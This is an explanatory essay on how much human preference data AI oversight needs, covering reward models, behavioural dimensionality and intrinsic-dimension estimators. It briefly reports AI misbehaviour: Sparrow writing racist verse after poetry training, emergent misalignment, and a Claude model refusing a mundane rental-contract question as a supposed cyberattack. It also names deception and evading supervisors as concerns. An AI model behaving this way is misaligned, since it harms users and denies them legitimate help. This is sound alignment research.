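# How many dimensions does a model's behaviour have, and how much preference data does oversight need?

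## What is being asked, and what would have to be true for the answer to be good news?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have trillions of them. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports 2.8 trillion parameters for the open model of that name from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Once a model can predict text, its developers steer it partly by showing people two answers to the same prompt (the text a user gives the model) and recording which they prefer. Developers have far fewer of these judgements than the largest models have parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, and about a million pairs of answers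 for Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI.

How much human judgement it takes to oversee a model depends on how many independent ways its behaviour can vary, and on whether the judgements cover all of them. With 2.8 trillion parameters and a million judgements, there are 2.8 million parameters for each judgement, and a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. But the comparisons do not have to fix every parameter. The model learns grammar, geography and the syntax of programming languages from earlier training on text, so the comparisons only have to settle how it should use what it has learned. If that involves a few hundred independent quantities, a million judgements may be enough. If it involves hundreds of millions, or if the situations that matter most for safety rarely appear among the prompts, a million will not be enough.

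### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Both answers may be wrong, so the better one is not necessarily good. Annotators sometimes mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers usually keep only the winner. Lambert says that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and the method relies on this difference. Developers also use other language models to make some of the judgements, but the share made by humans for the latest models is unknown.

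During training, a model produces far more answers than people could read, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, that can score any answer. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and the extra layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them.

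To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference of their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, through the logistic function,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which is about 0.13 if it scored the winner two points higher and about 2.13 if it scored the winner two points lower. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Both answers in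 a pair respond to the same prompt, so the data don't determine how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to another.

The language model then trains against the learned reward. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Written out, it looks for the policy $\pi$ (the model's rule for choosing answers) that maximises

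$$\text{average reward} \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the second term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons directly.

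No person looks at most of the answers that earn the reward, so the scores have to be right on whatever the model ends up writing, which may differ a good deal from what the annotators saw. As Lambert explains, this is one reason developers prefer comparisons between answers from the model they are training, or a closely related one, and some collect new comparisons after each round.

### Dimension and coverage

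If you roll a sheet of paper into a loose spiral and scatter ink dots over it, you need three numbers to record where each dot is in the room. The ambient dimension of the data, the number of coordinates used to record it, is therefore three. Two numbers are enough to locate a dot on the paper itself: the angle $t$ through which the spiral has turned when it reaches the dot, and the height $h$. These determine the dot's position in the room, for instance as $(t\cos t,\; h,\; t\sin t)$. The intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of independent coordinates that describe the data locally without losing information, is therefore two. The definition includes "locally" because a surface may close up on itself. Two coordinates describe any small patch of a globe, but no single pair covers the whole globe without a break somewhere.

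How hard a function is to learn depends on more than the number of dimensions in the data. The rolled sheet has only two intrinsic dimensions, but it extends in all three directions of the room, and a score that rises steadily along the paper is not a weighted sum of the three room coordinates. A score on the sheet can be simple, such as one that rises with $t$, or it can be very irregular. Learning an irregular score takes a great many comparisons, even on a two-dimensional sheet.

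Coverage is a separate matter. It means how well the collected comparisons probe every direction or situation on which later behaviour depends. Suppose that an answer's score is a weighted sum of three qualities, its accuracy $a$, its politeness $p$ and its candour about mistakes $c$. The difference between two answers is then

$$r_A - r_B = w_1(a_A - a_B) + w_2(p_A - p_B) + w_3(c_A - c_B).$$

If the two answers in every pair are equally candid, the last term is always zero, so the weight $w_3$ never affects the probability of any recorded choice. Even a million such pairs would provide no information about $w_3$, although there are only three dimensions.

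Geoffrey Irving, who worked on language models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described a case like this in a 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, a DeepMind team had a model, Sparrow, that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. The team then trained it on some poetry. It still behaved well on factual questions, but it readily wrote vile racist verse. This is a recollection about one old model, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It is still a clear example of a gap in coverage, because the good conduct that training had secured in one kind of text did not carry over to another.

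### Five different things that have a dimension

Researchers who call a model's behaviour "low-dimensional" may have measured any of five things, and one of these can be small when another is large.

The most common measurements concern representations, the vectors of numbers a network computes for an input at a given layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of roughly 5 to 38 in models whose representations have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. These figures measure how the inputs in particular data sets spread out inside the network, but not what the model does with those inputs.

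We can also count the dimensions of the change in weights that alters a model's behaviour. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A low-rank adapter, a small trainable change that moves the matrix in only a few directions, needs just 8,192 numbers if it uses one direction, because it is then one column multiplied by one row. When a change this small turns a polite model into a rude one, the difference between the two is low-dimensional, but working out how polite the model should be on each occasion is a separate problem.

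A third kind of study compares whole models. Researchers run many models through many tests and ask how many underlying factors account for the differences in results. The factors they find depend on which models they include. If a hundred models all flatter their users to the same degree, the analysis will find no flattery dimension, however much flattery matters.

Human preferences also have some number of dimensions. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into a judgement, and objects that reward models reduce them all to one number. The dimensions can be counted as the qualities one person responds to or as the ways people disagree with each other, and the two counts can differ.

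Finally, the dimension of the reward function to be learned is the number of independent quantities that someone must fix to specify it. This can be large even though the function's output is always a single number. Suppose people care about ten qualities of an answer, but the weight they give each one depends on the situation. For example, they might welcome bluntness in a code review but find it cruel after a bereavement. With fifty kinds of situation, there are five hundred weights to specify.

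*Alignment is Localized* (2025) provides a real case to compare with that arithmetic. The researchers took one language model before and after direct preference optimisation and copied internal activations from the trained version into the original, which made the original behave more as the preference data favoured. A small set of directions reproduced most of the effect. They tested only one pair of models. Even if the result holds generally, it shows that the effect of the training was compact inside the network. The judgements behind the preference data may still have depended on many features of each conversation.

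The number of comparisons needed depends most directly on the reward function. Each of the other four counts is relevant only under a further assumption, for instance that the right score is a simple function of the model's representations, or that the differences among today's models include every way a future model could go wrong.

### The hope for a thousand dimensions

Africa and Irving (2026) give the most explicit statement of the optimistic view in *Thousand-dimensional structure*, a research agenda from Resolution. Irving co-founded Resolution to work on the alignment of superintelligence, which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to behave as people intend. They argue that alignment would probably fail if it required someone to pin down a trillion separate numbers, because nobody understands training well enough. If models differed only along one line from good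 to evil, finding the right end would be enough, but they think neither models nor life is that simple. They hope that a structure of perhaps a thousand dimensions describes how different aspects of a model's behaviour go together.

The thousand is Africa and Irving's guess at a useful order of magnitude, and they present it as a hope. They support it with experiments in which changing one aspect of behaviour moved many others. The best known example is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. The coupling can also help. In work they cite by Jagadeesh and colleagues, devoting a small fraction of training to beneficial traits such as honesty improved results on 44 of 53 alignment tests outside the training data.

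Africa and Irving trace the coupling between behaviours to the text from which models first learn. Many people wrote that text, in many circumstances, and one fact about a writer and a context predicts others. For example, someone who writes malicious code is more likely than average to be malicious elsewhere. A program that learns to predict the next word predicts better by using every such correlation, and next-word prediction cannot separate the correlations developers want to keep from those they want to break. On this account, the model acquires something like a range of characters, and later training shifts it towards some of them, with all their traits.

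Suppose, as a toy example, that a model either has or lacks each of twenty behaviours. If the behaviours are independent, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, and a developer has twenty separate questions to settle. If one underlying trait fixes all twenty, there are two combinations and one question. Real coupling would be looser, with exceptions that might matter a great deal. Still, a million comparisons would provide a thousand per dimension if behaviour had a thousand dimensions, but only one for every million dimensions if it had a trillion.

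Africa and Irving describe the saving in data as lower sample complexity, meaning that fewer examples are needed to reach a given accuracy, and note that this would leave more effort for each example. Experts could spend an hour on each difficult comparison if a project needed two thousand of them, but not if it needed a million. Africa and Irving also expect that less accurate data and less exact training could be enough. Because developers increasingly train models on text written by earlier models, they further hope that some point in the low-dimensional space might lead, over successive generations, to a superintelligent system that is still aligned.

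### The argument in four premises

The hopeful conclusion is that a modest number of comparisons can determine how a model behaves where safety is at stake, such as whether it deceives its users, helps an attacker, or evades the people who supervise it. This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. Safety-relevant behaviour varies along few dimensions.
2. The number of comparisons needed grows with that number of dimensions, and not with the number of parameters.
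3. The comparisons that developers collect reach all of those dimensions.
4. The dimensions stay the same under further training and in deployment.

If behaviour has more dimensions than hoped, developers can at least try to buy more data. But if the comparisons miss a dimension, more comparisons of the same kind will not help, as the example of the equally candid answers showed. If the dimensions change as the model develops, data that were once sufficient go out of date.

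**Few dimensions.** Researchers can count dimensions in representations and adapters, in the test results of many models, or in records of human choices. The count depends on what they include in the data set. Prediction is a harder test than counting. If ten dimensions cover all safety-relevant behaviour, a model's position on those ten should predict its results on tests that weren't used to find them. If every new batch of tests reveals new dimensions, the count is still incomplete.

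**Data that grow with dimension.** Part of this can be proved. Given the Bradley-Terry model, a mathematician can derive how fast the error in the weights shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and how that depends on the number of weights. The condition that is hardest to meet is usually that the relevant features are known beforehand. If ten relevant directions are hidden among 4,096 coordinates, finding them takes data too. So researchers also need to train reward models on larger and larger sets of comparisons and see whether the errors fall as the theory predicts.

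**Coverage.** The evidence comes from auditing the comparisons to see how often the two answers in a pair differ in the quality at issue, and which situations never occur. A situation that arises once in a hundred thousand prompts will turn up about ten times among a million prompts drawn at random. Tests in domains that the training left out, as Sparrow's at first left out poetry, show whether the gap in the data leads to bad behaviour, which it may not. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, objected that a much more capable model would surely apply a rule against racism to poetry too. If behaviours are coupled tightly enough, comparisons in one domain can substitute for comparisons in another, and the premise becomes far easier to satisfy. Irving replied that a current Claude model had just refused to answer a mundane question about his rental contract, apparently mistaking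 it for a cyberattack. He allowed that generalisation may well improve as models do, but thought that people should rely on it less than they now do.

**Stability.** Researchers can find the directions that matter in an early version of a model and check whether they still control behaviour after more training, or in the long autonomous tasks people now give models. They cannot run this check on systems beyond human level. Africa and Irving say that the structure cannot stay the same as models move past that level, since what a model picks up from human text reflects human-level behaviour. They hope that it will change predictably.

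Irving recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, sketched this disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. As Irving tells it, Amodei thought that good behaviour trained into a model would generalise as the model was scaled up. Irving expected a sudden shift somewhere past human level, with no data available from beyond it. He sees three substitutes for that missing data: experiments on the most capable models that exist, small experiments designed to reproduce an obstacle that would otherwise appear only later, and mathematical models of what a superintelligent system would do.

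## How is the intrinsic dimension of a data set estimated, and how far can the estimate be wrong?

The hope that a model's behaviour varies along few dimensions depends on estimates made from a finite number of points. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, for example, reports intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38, calculated only from the distances between representations. Researchers have proposed dozens of estimators, and two of them can differ tenfold on the same data.

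Intrinsic dimension is a property of the manifold the data points came from, meaning a smooth shape, such as a curve or a sheet, that looks flat from close up. A finite set of points has no intrinsic dimension of its own. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, point out that you can always draw a single curve through all the points, so that one number, the position along the curve, identifies each of them. Such a curve would bend wildly and put close neighbours far apart, which would make it a useless description, but the points alone don't rule it out. An estimate of intrinsic dimension is therefore a guess about the manifold from a sample.

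### Counting directions by variance

The simplest estimate is linear and uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, called principal components, and ranks them by variance. Their variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. The linear dimension is the number of top-ranked components needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, often 90% or 95%, so it depends on that choice.

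The participation ratio is a measure of effective dimension, a count of the directions that carry most of the variance, and it needs no such threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. If $m$ components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio equals $m$. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give $100/66$, or about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

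Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have a variance of one half along each axis, so capturing 90% of the variance takes both components, and the participation ratio is $1^2/(\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2$. But a single angle locates any point on the circle, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. The gap can be arbitrarily large. The closed curve $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$ has a participation ratio of 100, but its intrinsic dimension is still 1 because $t$ locates any point on it.

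Estimates based on variance can also be too low. Suppose that data have ten independent coordinates, one with a variance of 91 and nine with a variance of 1 each. One component carries 91% of the variance and the participation ratio is 1.2, although describing a point takes all ten numbers. A rare behaviour adds little variance, so these estimates can easily leave it out.

### Dimension as a rate of growth

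Nonlinear definitions depend on how fast some quantity grows with scale. For the box-counting dimension, one covers the data with boxes of side $\varepsilon$ and counts the boxes, $N(\varepsilon)$. Halving the side doubles the count for a curve, quadruples it for a sheet and multiplies it by eight for a solid. The dimension is the exponent of that growth,

$$d_B = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\log N(\varepsilon)}{\log (1/\varepsilon)}.$$

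A box counts once whether it holds one point or a million. The correlation dimension does depend on where the data are dense, because it counts pairs. If $C(\varepsilon)$ is the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than $\varepsilon$, then

$$d_C = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\log C(\varepsilon)}{\log \varepsilon}.$$

The pointwise dimension applies the same idea at a single point $x$. It is the limit of $\log p(x,r)/\log r$ as $r$ shrinks, where $p(x,r)$ is the probability that a new data point lands within distance $r$ of $x$. It can vary across a data set. For example, if you glue a thread to the edge of a sheet of paper, the pointwise dimension is 2 on the paper and 1 on the thread. Binnie and colleagues note that these definitions all agree on a smooth manifold with a well-behaved density. They can disagree on fractals, where the dimension need not be a whole number.

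Dimension is defined in the limit of small distances. The distances in a real sample are never that small, which distorts every practical estimator in some way. On the unit circle, for example, the share of points within distance $r$ of a given point is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r/2)$. For small $r$ this is close to $r/\pi$, so doubling the radius doubles the share and the dimension is 1. But a radius of 1 covers a third of the circle and a radius of 2 covers all of it, so doubling the radius triples the share and the apparent dimension is $\log 3/\log 2$, or about 1.58.

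### From neighbour counts to an estimate

A ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions has volume $V_d r^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of the ball of radius 1. If the density of points near $x$ is roughly constant at $\rho$, the expected number of neighbours within $r$ is $\rho V_d r^d$. The density is unknown, but it cancels from the ratio of expected counts at two radii, so doubling the radius multiplies the expected count by $2^d$.

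Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned this into an estimator in 2004. Take a point's $k$ nearest neighbours, at distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_k$. A neighbour that lies somewhere inside the radius $r_k$ lies within a smaller distance $r$ with probability $(r/r_k)^d$. It follows that $\log(r_k/r)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. So one averages these logarithms over the $k-1$ closer neighbours and inverts the result:

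$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}.$$

This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of $d$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Replacing $k-1$ with $k-2$ in the numerator removes a small bias, and the variance is then $d^2/(k-3)$. With 20 neighbours in ten dimensions, the standard deviation at a single point is about 2.4, so the method needs an average over many points. Levina and Bickel used the ordinary mean, but David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani soon argued for averaging the inverses of the estimates, which makes a considerable difference when $k$ is small.

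A larger neighbourhood is less likely to be flat and evenly filled. For this reason Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, used only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Their estimator, TwoNN, follows from two volumes. The ball that reaches out to the nearest neighbour has volume $v_1 = V_d r_1^d$, and the shell between that neighbour and the next has volume $v_2 = V_d(r_2^d - r_1^d)$. If the density is constant, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution, and $v_2/v_1$ exceeds any number $s$ with probability $1/(1+s)$. Write $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Then $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$, and so

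$$P(\mu > m) = \frac{1}{1 + (m^d - 1)} = m^{-d}.$$

This is a Pareto law with exponent $d$, and the density has dropped out. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest one. On a sheet it is a quarter, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand. Since $\log\mu$ has mean $1/d$, the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i}.$$

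Facco and colleagues estimate $d$ by plotting $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ against $\log\mu$, where $F(\mu)$ is the share of ratios up to $\mu$, and fitting a straight line through the origin whose slope is $d$. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios. In one of their tests, on 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth. For a uniform 14-dimensional cube, leaving them out changed the slope only slightly, from 14.09 to 13.91.

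Gride, from Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, extends TwoNN to neighbours farther out. It uses the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$, usually with $n_2 = 2n_1$, whose probability density is

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\, n_1)\;\mu^{(n_2-1)d+1}},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, here just a constant that makes the total probability 1. Setting $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ gives back the Pareto law. In general there is no closed formula for the best $d$, but the likelihood has a single peak and a computer finds it easily. Raising $n_1$ gives an estimate at a coarser scale without discarding any data.

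### Five ratios worked by hand

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.10, 1.20, 1.35, 1.60 and 2.10. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.182, 0.300, 0.470 and 0.742, which add up to 1.790. TwoNN then estimates the dimension as $5/1.790$, or about 2.8.

Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate. The formula tends to overestimate the dimension in small samples, and Denti and colleagues correct this by replacing $N$ with $N-1$, which lowers the estimate to 2.2. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.7, so these five ratios are compatible with a one-dimensional curve and nearly with a six-dimensional shape. The relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so with a thousand points the standard deviation is about 3% of $d$, if the assumptions hold.

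An estimate of intrinsic dimension can be far wrong even when its interval is narrow. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a noisy spiral, a curve of dimension 1, in three-dimensional space. TwoNN estimated the dimension as 2.99, with an interval from 2.91 to 3.08. Gride gave 3.01 using each point's 2nd and 4th nearest neighbours, 2.70 using the 100th and 200th, 1.56 using the 250th and 500th, and 1.00 using the 750th and 1,500th. The intervals around the Gride estimates were very narrow, even where the estimates were wrong, because they measure only random sampling variation. The final estimate of 1.00 is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the same paper estimates for solid cubes of up to ten dimensions also fall towards 1 as the neighbourhoods grow to include most of the data. Someone who didn't know the true dimension would want to see the estimate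 hold steady over a range of scales before believing it.

### Where the errors come from

Noise spreads measured data in every coordinate, so the data usually lie only near a manifold. At distances smaller than the noise, they fill all the available dimensions. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, placed points on a five-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in ten coordinates and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate. The TwoNN estimator gave 7.0 instead of 5 with 500 points, and 7.8 with 2,000. More data made the estimate worse because each point's nearest neighbours were closer, so noise made up more of the distance to them.

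Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise, but they are more curved. Curvature matters most for local PCA, which runs a principal component analysis on each point's neighbourhood and counts the components with substantial variance. If the neighbourhood bends, it can count the bend as an extra dimension. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested local PCA on a three-dimensional surface that curves through six coordinates, and it estimated 5.8 dimensions from 500 points and 3.1 from 2,000. Methods that use only distances are less sensitive to bending. Binnie and colleagues found that one of these, the Levina-Bickel estimator, gave a slightly low estimate on a curved surface.

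The estimate depends on the size of the neighbourhoods used, which should be large compared with the noise and small compared with the bends in the surface the data lie on. There may be no such size, but where there is, the estimate stays roughly constant over a range of sizes. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane, added slight noise in 20 further directions, and ran TwoNN on random subsamples. With about 1,000 points the estimate stayed near 2, and with more it climbed, because neighbouring points were then close enough together for the noise to matter. Sometimes the dimension itself depends on scale, and then a figure given without a scale means little. *DADApy*, which describes a software package for such estimates, gives the example of a spiral that is one-dimensional from close up and two-dimensional from farther away. Facco and colleagues add that the exact dimension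 may not be the useful one. Each atom of a large molecule can move in three directions, so in principle the molecule's possible shapes have three times as many dimensions as it has atoms, but most of those movements are tiny and a chemist wants to know about the few large ones.

**Uneven density.** The Pareto law holds only if the density is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux drew 2,000 points from a ten-dimensional sphere and 2,000 from a twenty-dimensional one, using skewed sampling that crowded the points into some regions. TwoNN and local PCA both gave 6.4 for each sphere. Presumably the skew left most directions with too little spread for 2,000 points to reveal them. Prompts for a language model are also unevenly sampled, so a low estimate from its representations could have the same cause.

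**Too few points.** Cutting a twenty-dimensional cube in half along each side makes $2^{20}$ cells, about a million. Ten thousand points leave at least 99% of them empty, so even a point's nearest neighbour is far away. Points near an edge also have few neighbours on their outer side, and in a twenty-dimensional ball, 88% of the volume lies in the outer tenth of the radius. Estimates for high-dimensional data therefore tend to come out low. Even on an evenly sampled twenty-dimensional sphere, with no edge and no noise, 2,000 points gave estimates of 16.7 with TwoNN and 15.1 with Levina-Bickel. But an estimate isn't always a lower bound. When Binnie and colleagues sampled points from the set of all rotations in several dimensions, many estimators came out too high.

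There is also a classical limit on the dimension that a given number of points can reveal, which Binnie and colleagues cite from the mathematical physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle (1992). It concerns the correlation dimension. $N$ points form about $N^2/2$ pairs. Let $D$ be the diameter of the data, and suppose that the share of pairs closer than $\varepsilon$ is $(\varepsilon/D)^d$. For even one pair to be that close, $N^2(\varepsilon/D)^d$ has to be about 1 or more, and therefore

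$$d \lesssim \frac{2\log N}{\log(D/\varepsilon)}.$$

Following the growth over a tenfold range of distances means setting $D/\varepsilon = 10$. At most 6 dimensions can then be detected from a thousand points, and at most 12 from a million. Detecting 38 dimensions would require $10^{19}$ points.

Binnie and colleagues object that the derivation requires the share of pairs to grow as $r^d$ all the way up to the diameter, which is generally false and was false for the circle. TwoNN can also exceed the limit. Facco and colleagues got 13.9 for their 14-dimensional cube from 2,500 points, where the formula with a tenfold range would allow 6.8. They had joined the cube's opposite faces to remove its edges, so the conditions were close to ideal. TwoNN can exceed the limit because it uses only a very narrow range of distances. In 14 dimensions, half of all points have a second neighbour less than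 5% farther away than the nearest. A small departure from constant density within that 5% changes the estimate and is hard to detect from the data. An estimate of 38 from a few thousand representations is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on the assumption of constant density.

### Two surveys from 2025

Binnie and colleagues compared 13 estimators on 24 synthetic data sets, which had true dimensions from 1 to 70 and between 3 and 96 coordinates. They ran each test 20 times, on samples of 625 to 5,000 points. For each estimator, they recorded the best result it could reach with settings tuned to each data set, and the result with the same settings for every data set. Someone with real data can't tune the settings in this way, because they don't know the true dimension.

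Local PCA's estimate can be far off because it depends on the rule for deciding which variances count as substantial. The survey tried eight rules on the same neighbourhoods. For a flat twenty-dimensional data set, they gave estimates from 1.0 to 20.0, and the participation ratio gave 12.1. For a curved twelve-dimensional one, the estimates ranged from 11.1 to 23.3. Local PCA was correct nearly everywhere with the right setting, but finding that setting required knowing the true dimension.

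In these tests, no estimator performed satisfactorily on nonlinear data above dimension six. On the rest of the data, the strongest was expected simplex skewness (ESS). It takes the directions from the centre of a neighbourhood to its points and measures how close to perpendicular they are, which indicates dimension because random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. ESS did well without special tuning, handled small samples and flat data of high dimension well, and gave results that varied little from sample to sample.

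Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on 18 manifolds of dimension 1 to 20, with 500 and 2,000 points and 100 repetitions. They used even, skewed and noisy samples, and chose neighbourhood sizes by looking for stable estimates, without using the true dimension. They rank TwoNN and curvature-adjusted PCA (CA-PCA) highest. CA-PCA is a form of local PCA that fits a curved patch to each neighbourhood instead of a flat one. If TwoNN and CA-PCA give different results, they suggest getting a third estimate from DANCo, which compares the distances and angles among neighbours with those in simulated samples of each possible dimension.

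The surveys rank different methods best, but they did not test the same set. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux left out ESS, and Binnie and colleagues left out CA-PCA. They mostly agree on the methods they both tested. Both find that TwoNN works well in low dimensions and poorly in high ones, that DANCo is better in high dimensions, and that noise harms nearly every method.

On clean, even samples of 2,000 points, CA-PCA estimated the dimension of the twenty-dimensional sphere as 20.2. This doesn't contradict the conclusion about dimension six, because that sphere bends into only one extra dimension. The shapes that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux bent through many coordinates were all three-dimensional, so their tests don't cover high-dimensional shapes bent this way, the hard case in which Binnie and colleagues found every estimator inadequate.

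Their tests on real data are more worrying for anyone who studies neural networks:

| Data | Expected dimension | TwoNN | Levina-Bickel | Local PCA | CA-PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 698 images of a sculpted face | 3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| 6,742 images of a handwritten 1 | 8–11 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 | 84.7 |
| 6,240 recordings of spoken letters | 16–22 | 9.1 | 14.3 | 34.4 | 54.2 |

CA-PCA, which was nearly perfect on synthetic shapes, was wrong by a factor of about eight on the faces and the handwritten digits. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that the large number of coordinates is the cause, because many small variances can add up to a misleading total. Each face image has 4,096 pixels, which matches the number of coordinates in the larger representations in the previous section. DANCo also failed when they ran it unadapted, often returning a number close to the number of coordinates,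 though adapted versions in earlier studies had landed inside the expected ranges. The face images are the best test of the three data sets because their expected dimension of 3 comes from how the pictures were made, with the camera moving in two ways and the light in one. The expected ranges for the digits and the letters come from earlier estimates and could share their errors.

Neither survey tested an intrinsic dimension above 70. On the 70-dimensional cube, the eight rules for local PCA gave estimates between 1 and 55. Local PCA can never return more dimensions than there are neighbours, so detecting a thousand, the number Africa and Irving hope for, would take more than a thousand points in every small neighbourhood.

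### A procedure for a new data set

Both surveys recommend trying a range of settings, and Binnie and colleagues also recommend trying a range of estimators. This advice and the errors above suggest roughly the following.

1. Use estimators that rest on different assumptions, and publish all the results. Levina-Bickel, TwoNN and Gride, the three in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, all start from a locally constant density, so they can agree and still be wrong together. Local PCA and ESS would add more independent evidence.
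2. Repeat the estimates at several scales, by raising $n_1$ in Gride or running TwoNN on smaller and smaller subsamples. Look for a plateau and report the scale at which it occurs. If there isn't one, report the whole curve.
3. Draw the TwoNN graph and check that it is straight. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* describes a family of proteins for which the graph was curved, because the measure of distance between sequences could not exceed 1. No single slope fitted it, so the method could not be applied as it stood.
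4. Make synthetic controls of known dimension, some below the estimate and some well above it, with the same number of points and coordinates as the real data and similar noise and unevenness. Run them with identical settings. If controls of dimension 10 and 20 both come out at 6.4, as the skewed spheres did with TwoNN, then a measured 6.4 cannot exclude 20. Turning the controls into a correction factor is riskier, since Binnie and colleagues found that a correction fitted to one family of shapes can make the estimate worse on another.

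## What do dimension estimates of neural representations show?

Researchers who run these estimators on a neural network nearly always get a number far below the ambient dimension. For language models whose representations have 4,096 coordinates, typical estimates lie between about ten and a few dozen. Whether this means that such a model varies internally in only a few dozen independent ways depends on which points the researchers measured, and on whether the estimators measure dimension at all on a network.

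### Choosing the points

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it. A model with 32 layers therefore turns a 1,000-token document into 32,000 vectors, and researchers have to decide which of them to include in the data set.

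Many studies take thousands of short texts and keep only the last token's vector from each, because only that vector can draw on the whole text. Each point then represents a text, and the estimate describes how texts differ from one another inside the model. If they use every token of a single document instead, each point represents a place in that document, and the estimate describes how varied the document is. They can also pool tokens from a whole collection and estimate the dimension around each one, which shows how the dimension varies across the collection.

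The estimate also depends on the layer, because vectors in the early layers still mostly reflect the input words, while those in the last layers reflect what the model is about to predict. The size of the neighbourhood matters too, and it has an extra effect in language because vectors for the same word lie close together.

### A rise and a fall

Later studies keep finding that the estimated dimension rises and then falls through a network's layers, a pattern first seen in image classifiers. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, ran TwoNN, the two-neighbour estimator, on 14 networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories, using 500 photographs from each of seven categories. In most of the networks, the estimate climbed to between 100 and 120 in the first part of the network and then fell steadily. In the last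 hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 coordinates, the estimate was between 12 and 25, measured on about 2,000 photographs from all the categories. The networks with the lowest final estimates made the fewest errors on new photographs, with a correlation of 0.94. Ansuini and colleagues treat values above about 20 as lower bounds, so the true peak may be higher.

They also compared TwoNN with a linear count of dimensions. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions, but it took about 200 principal components to capture 90% of the variance. They concluded that the points lie on a strongly curved, low-dimensional surface. For random points with the same covariances and no other structure, the TwoNN estimate was roughly a hundred times higher.

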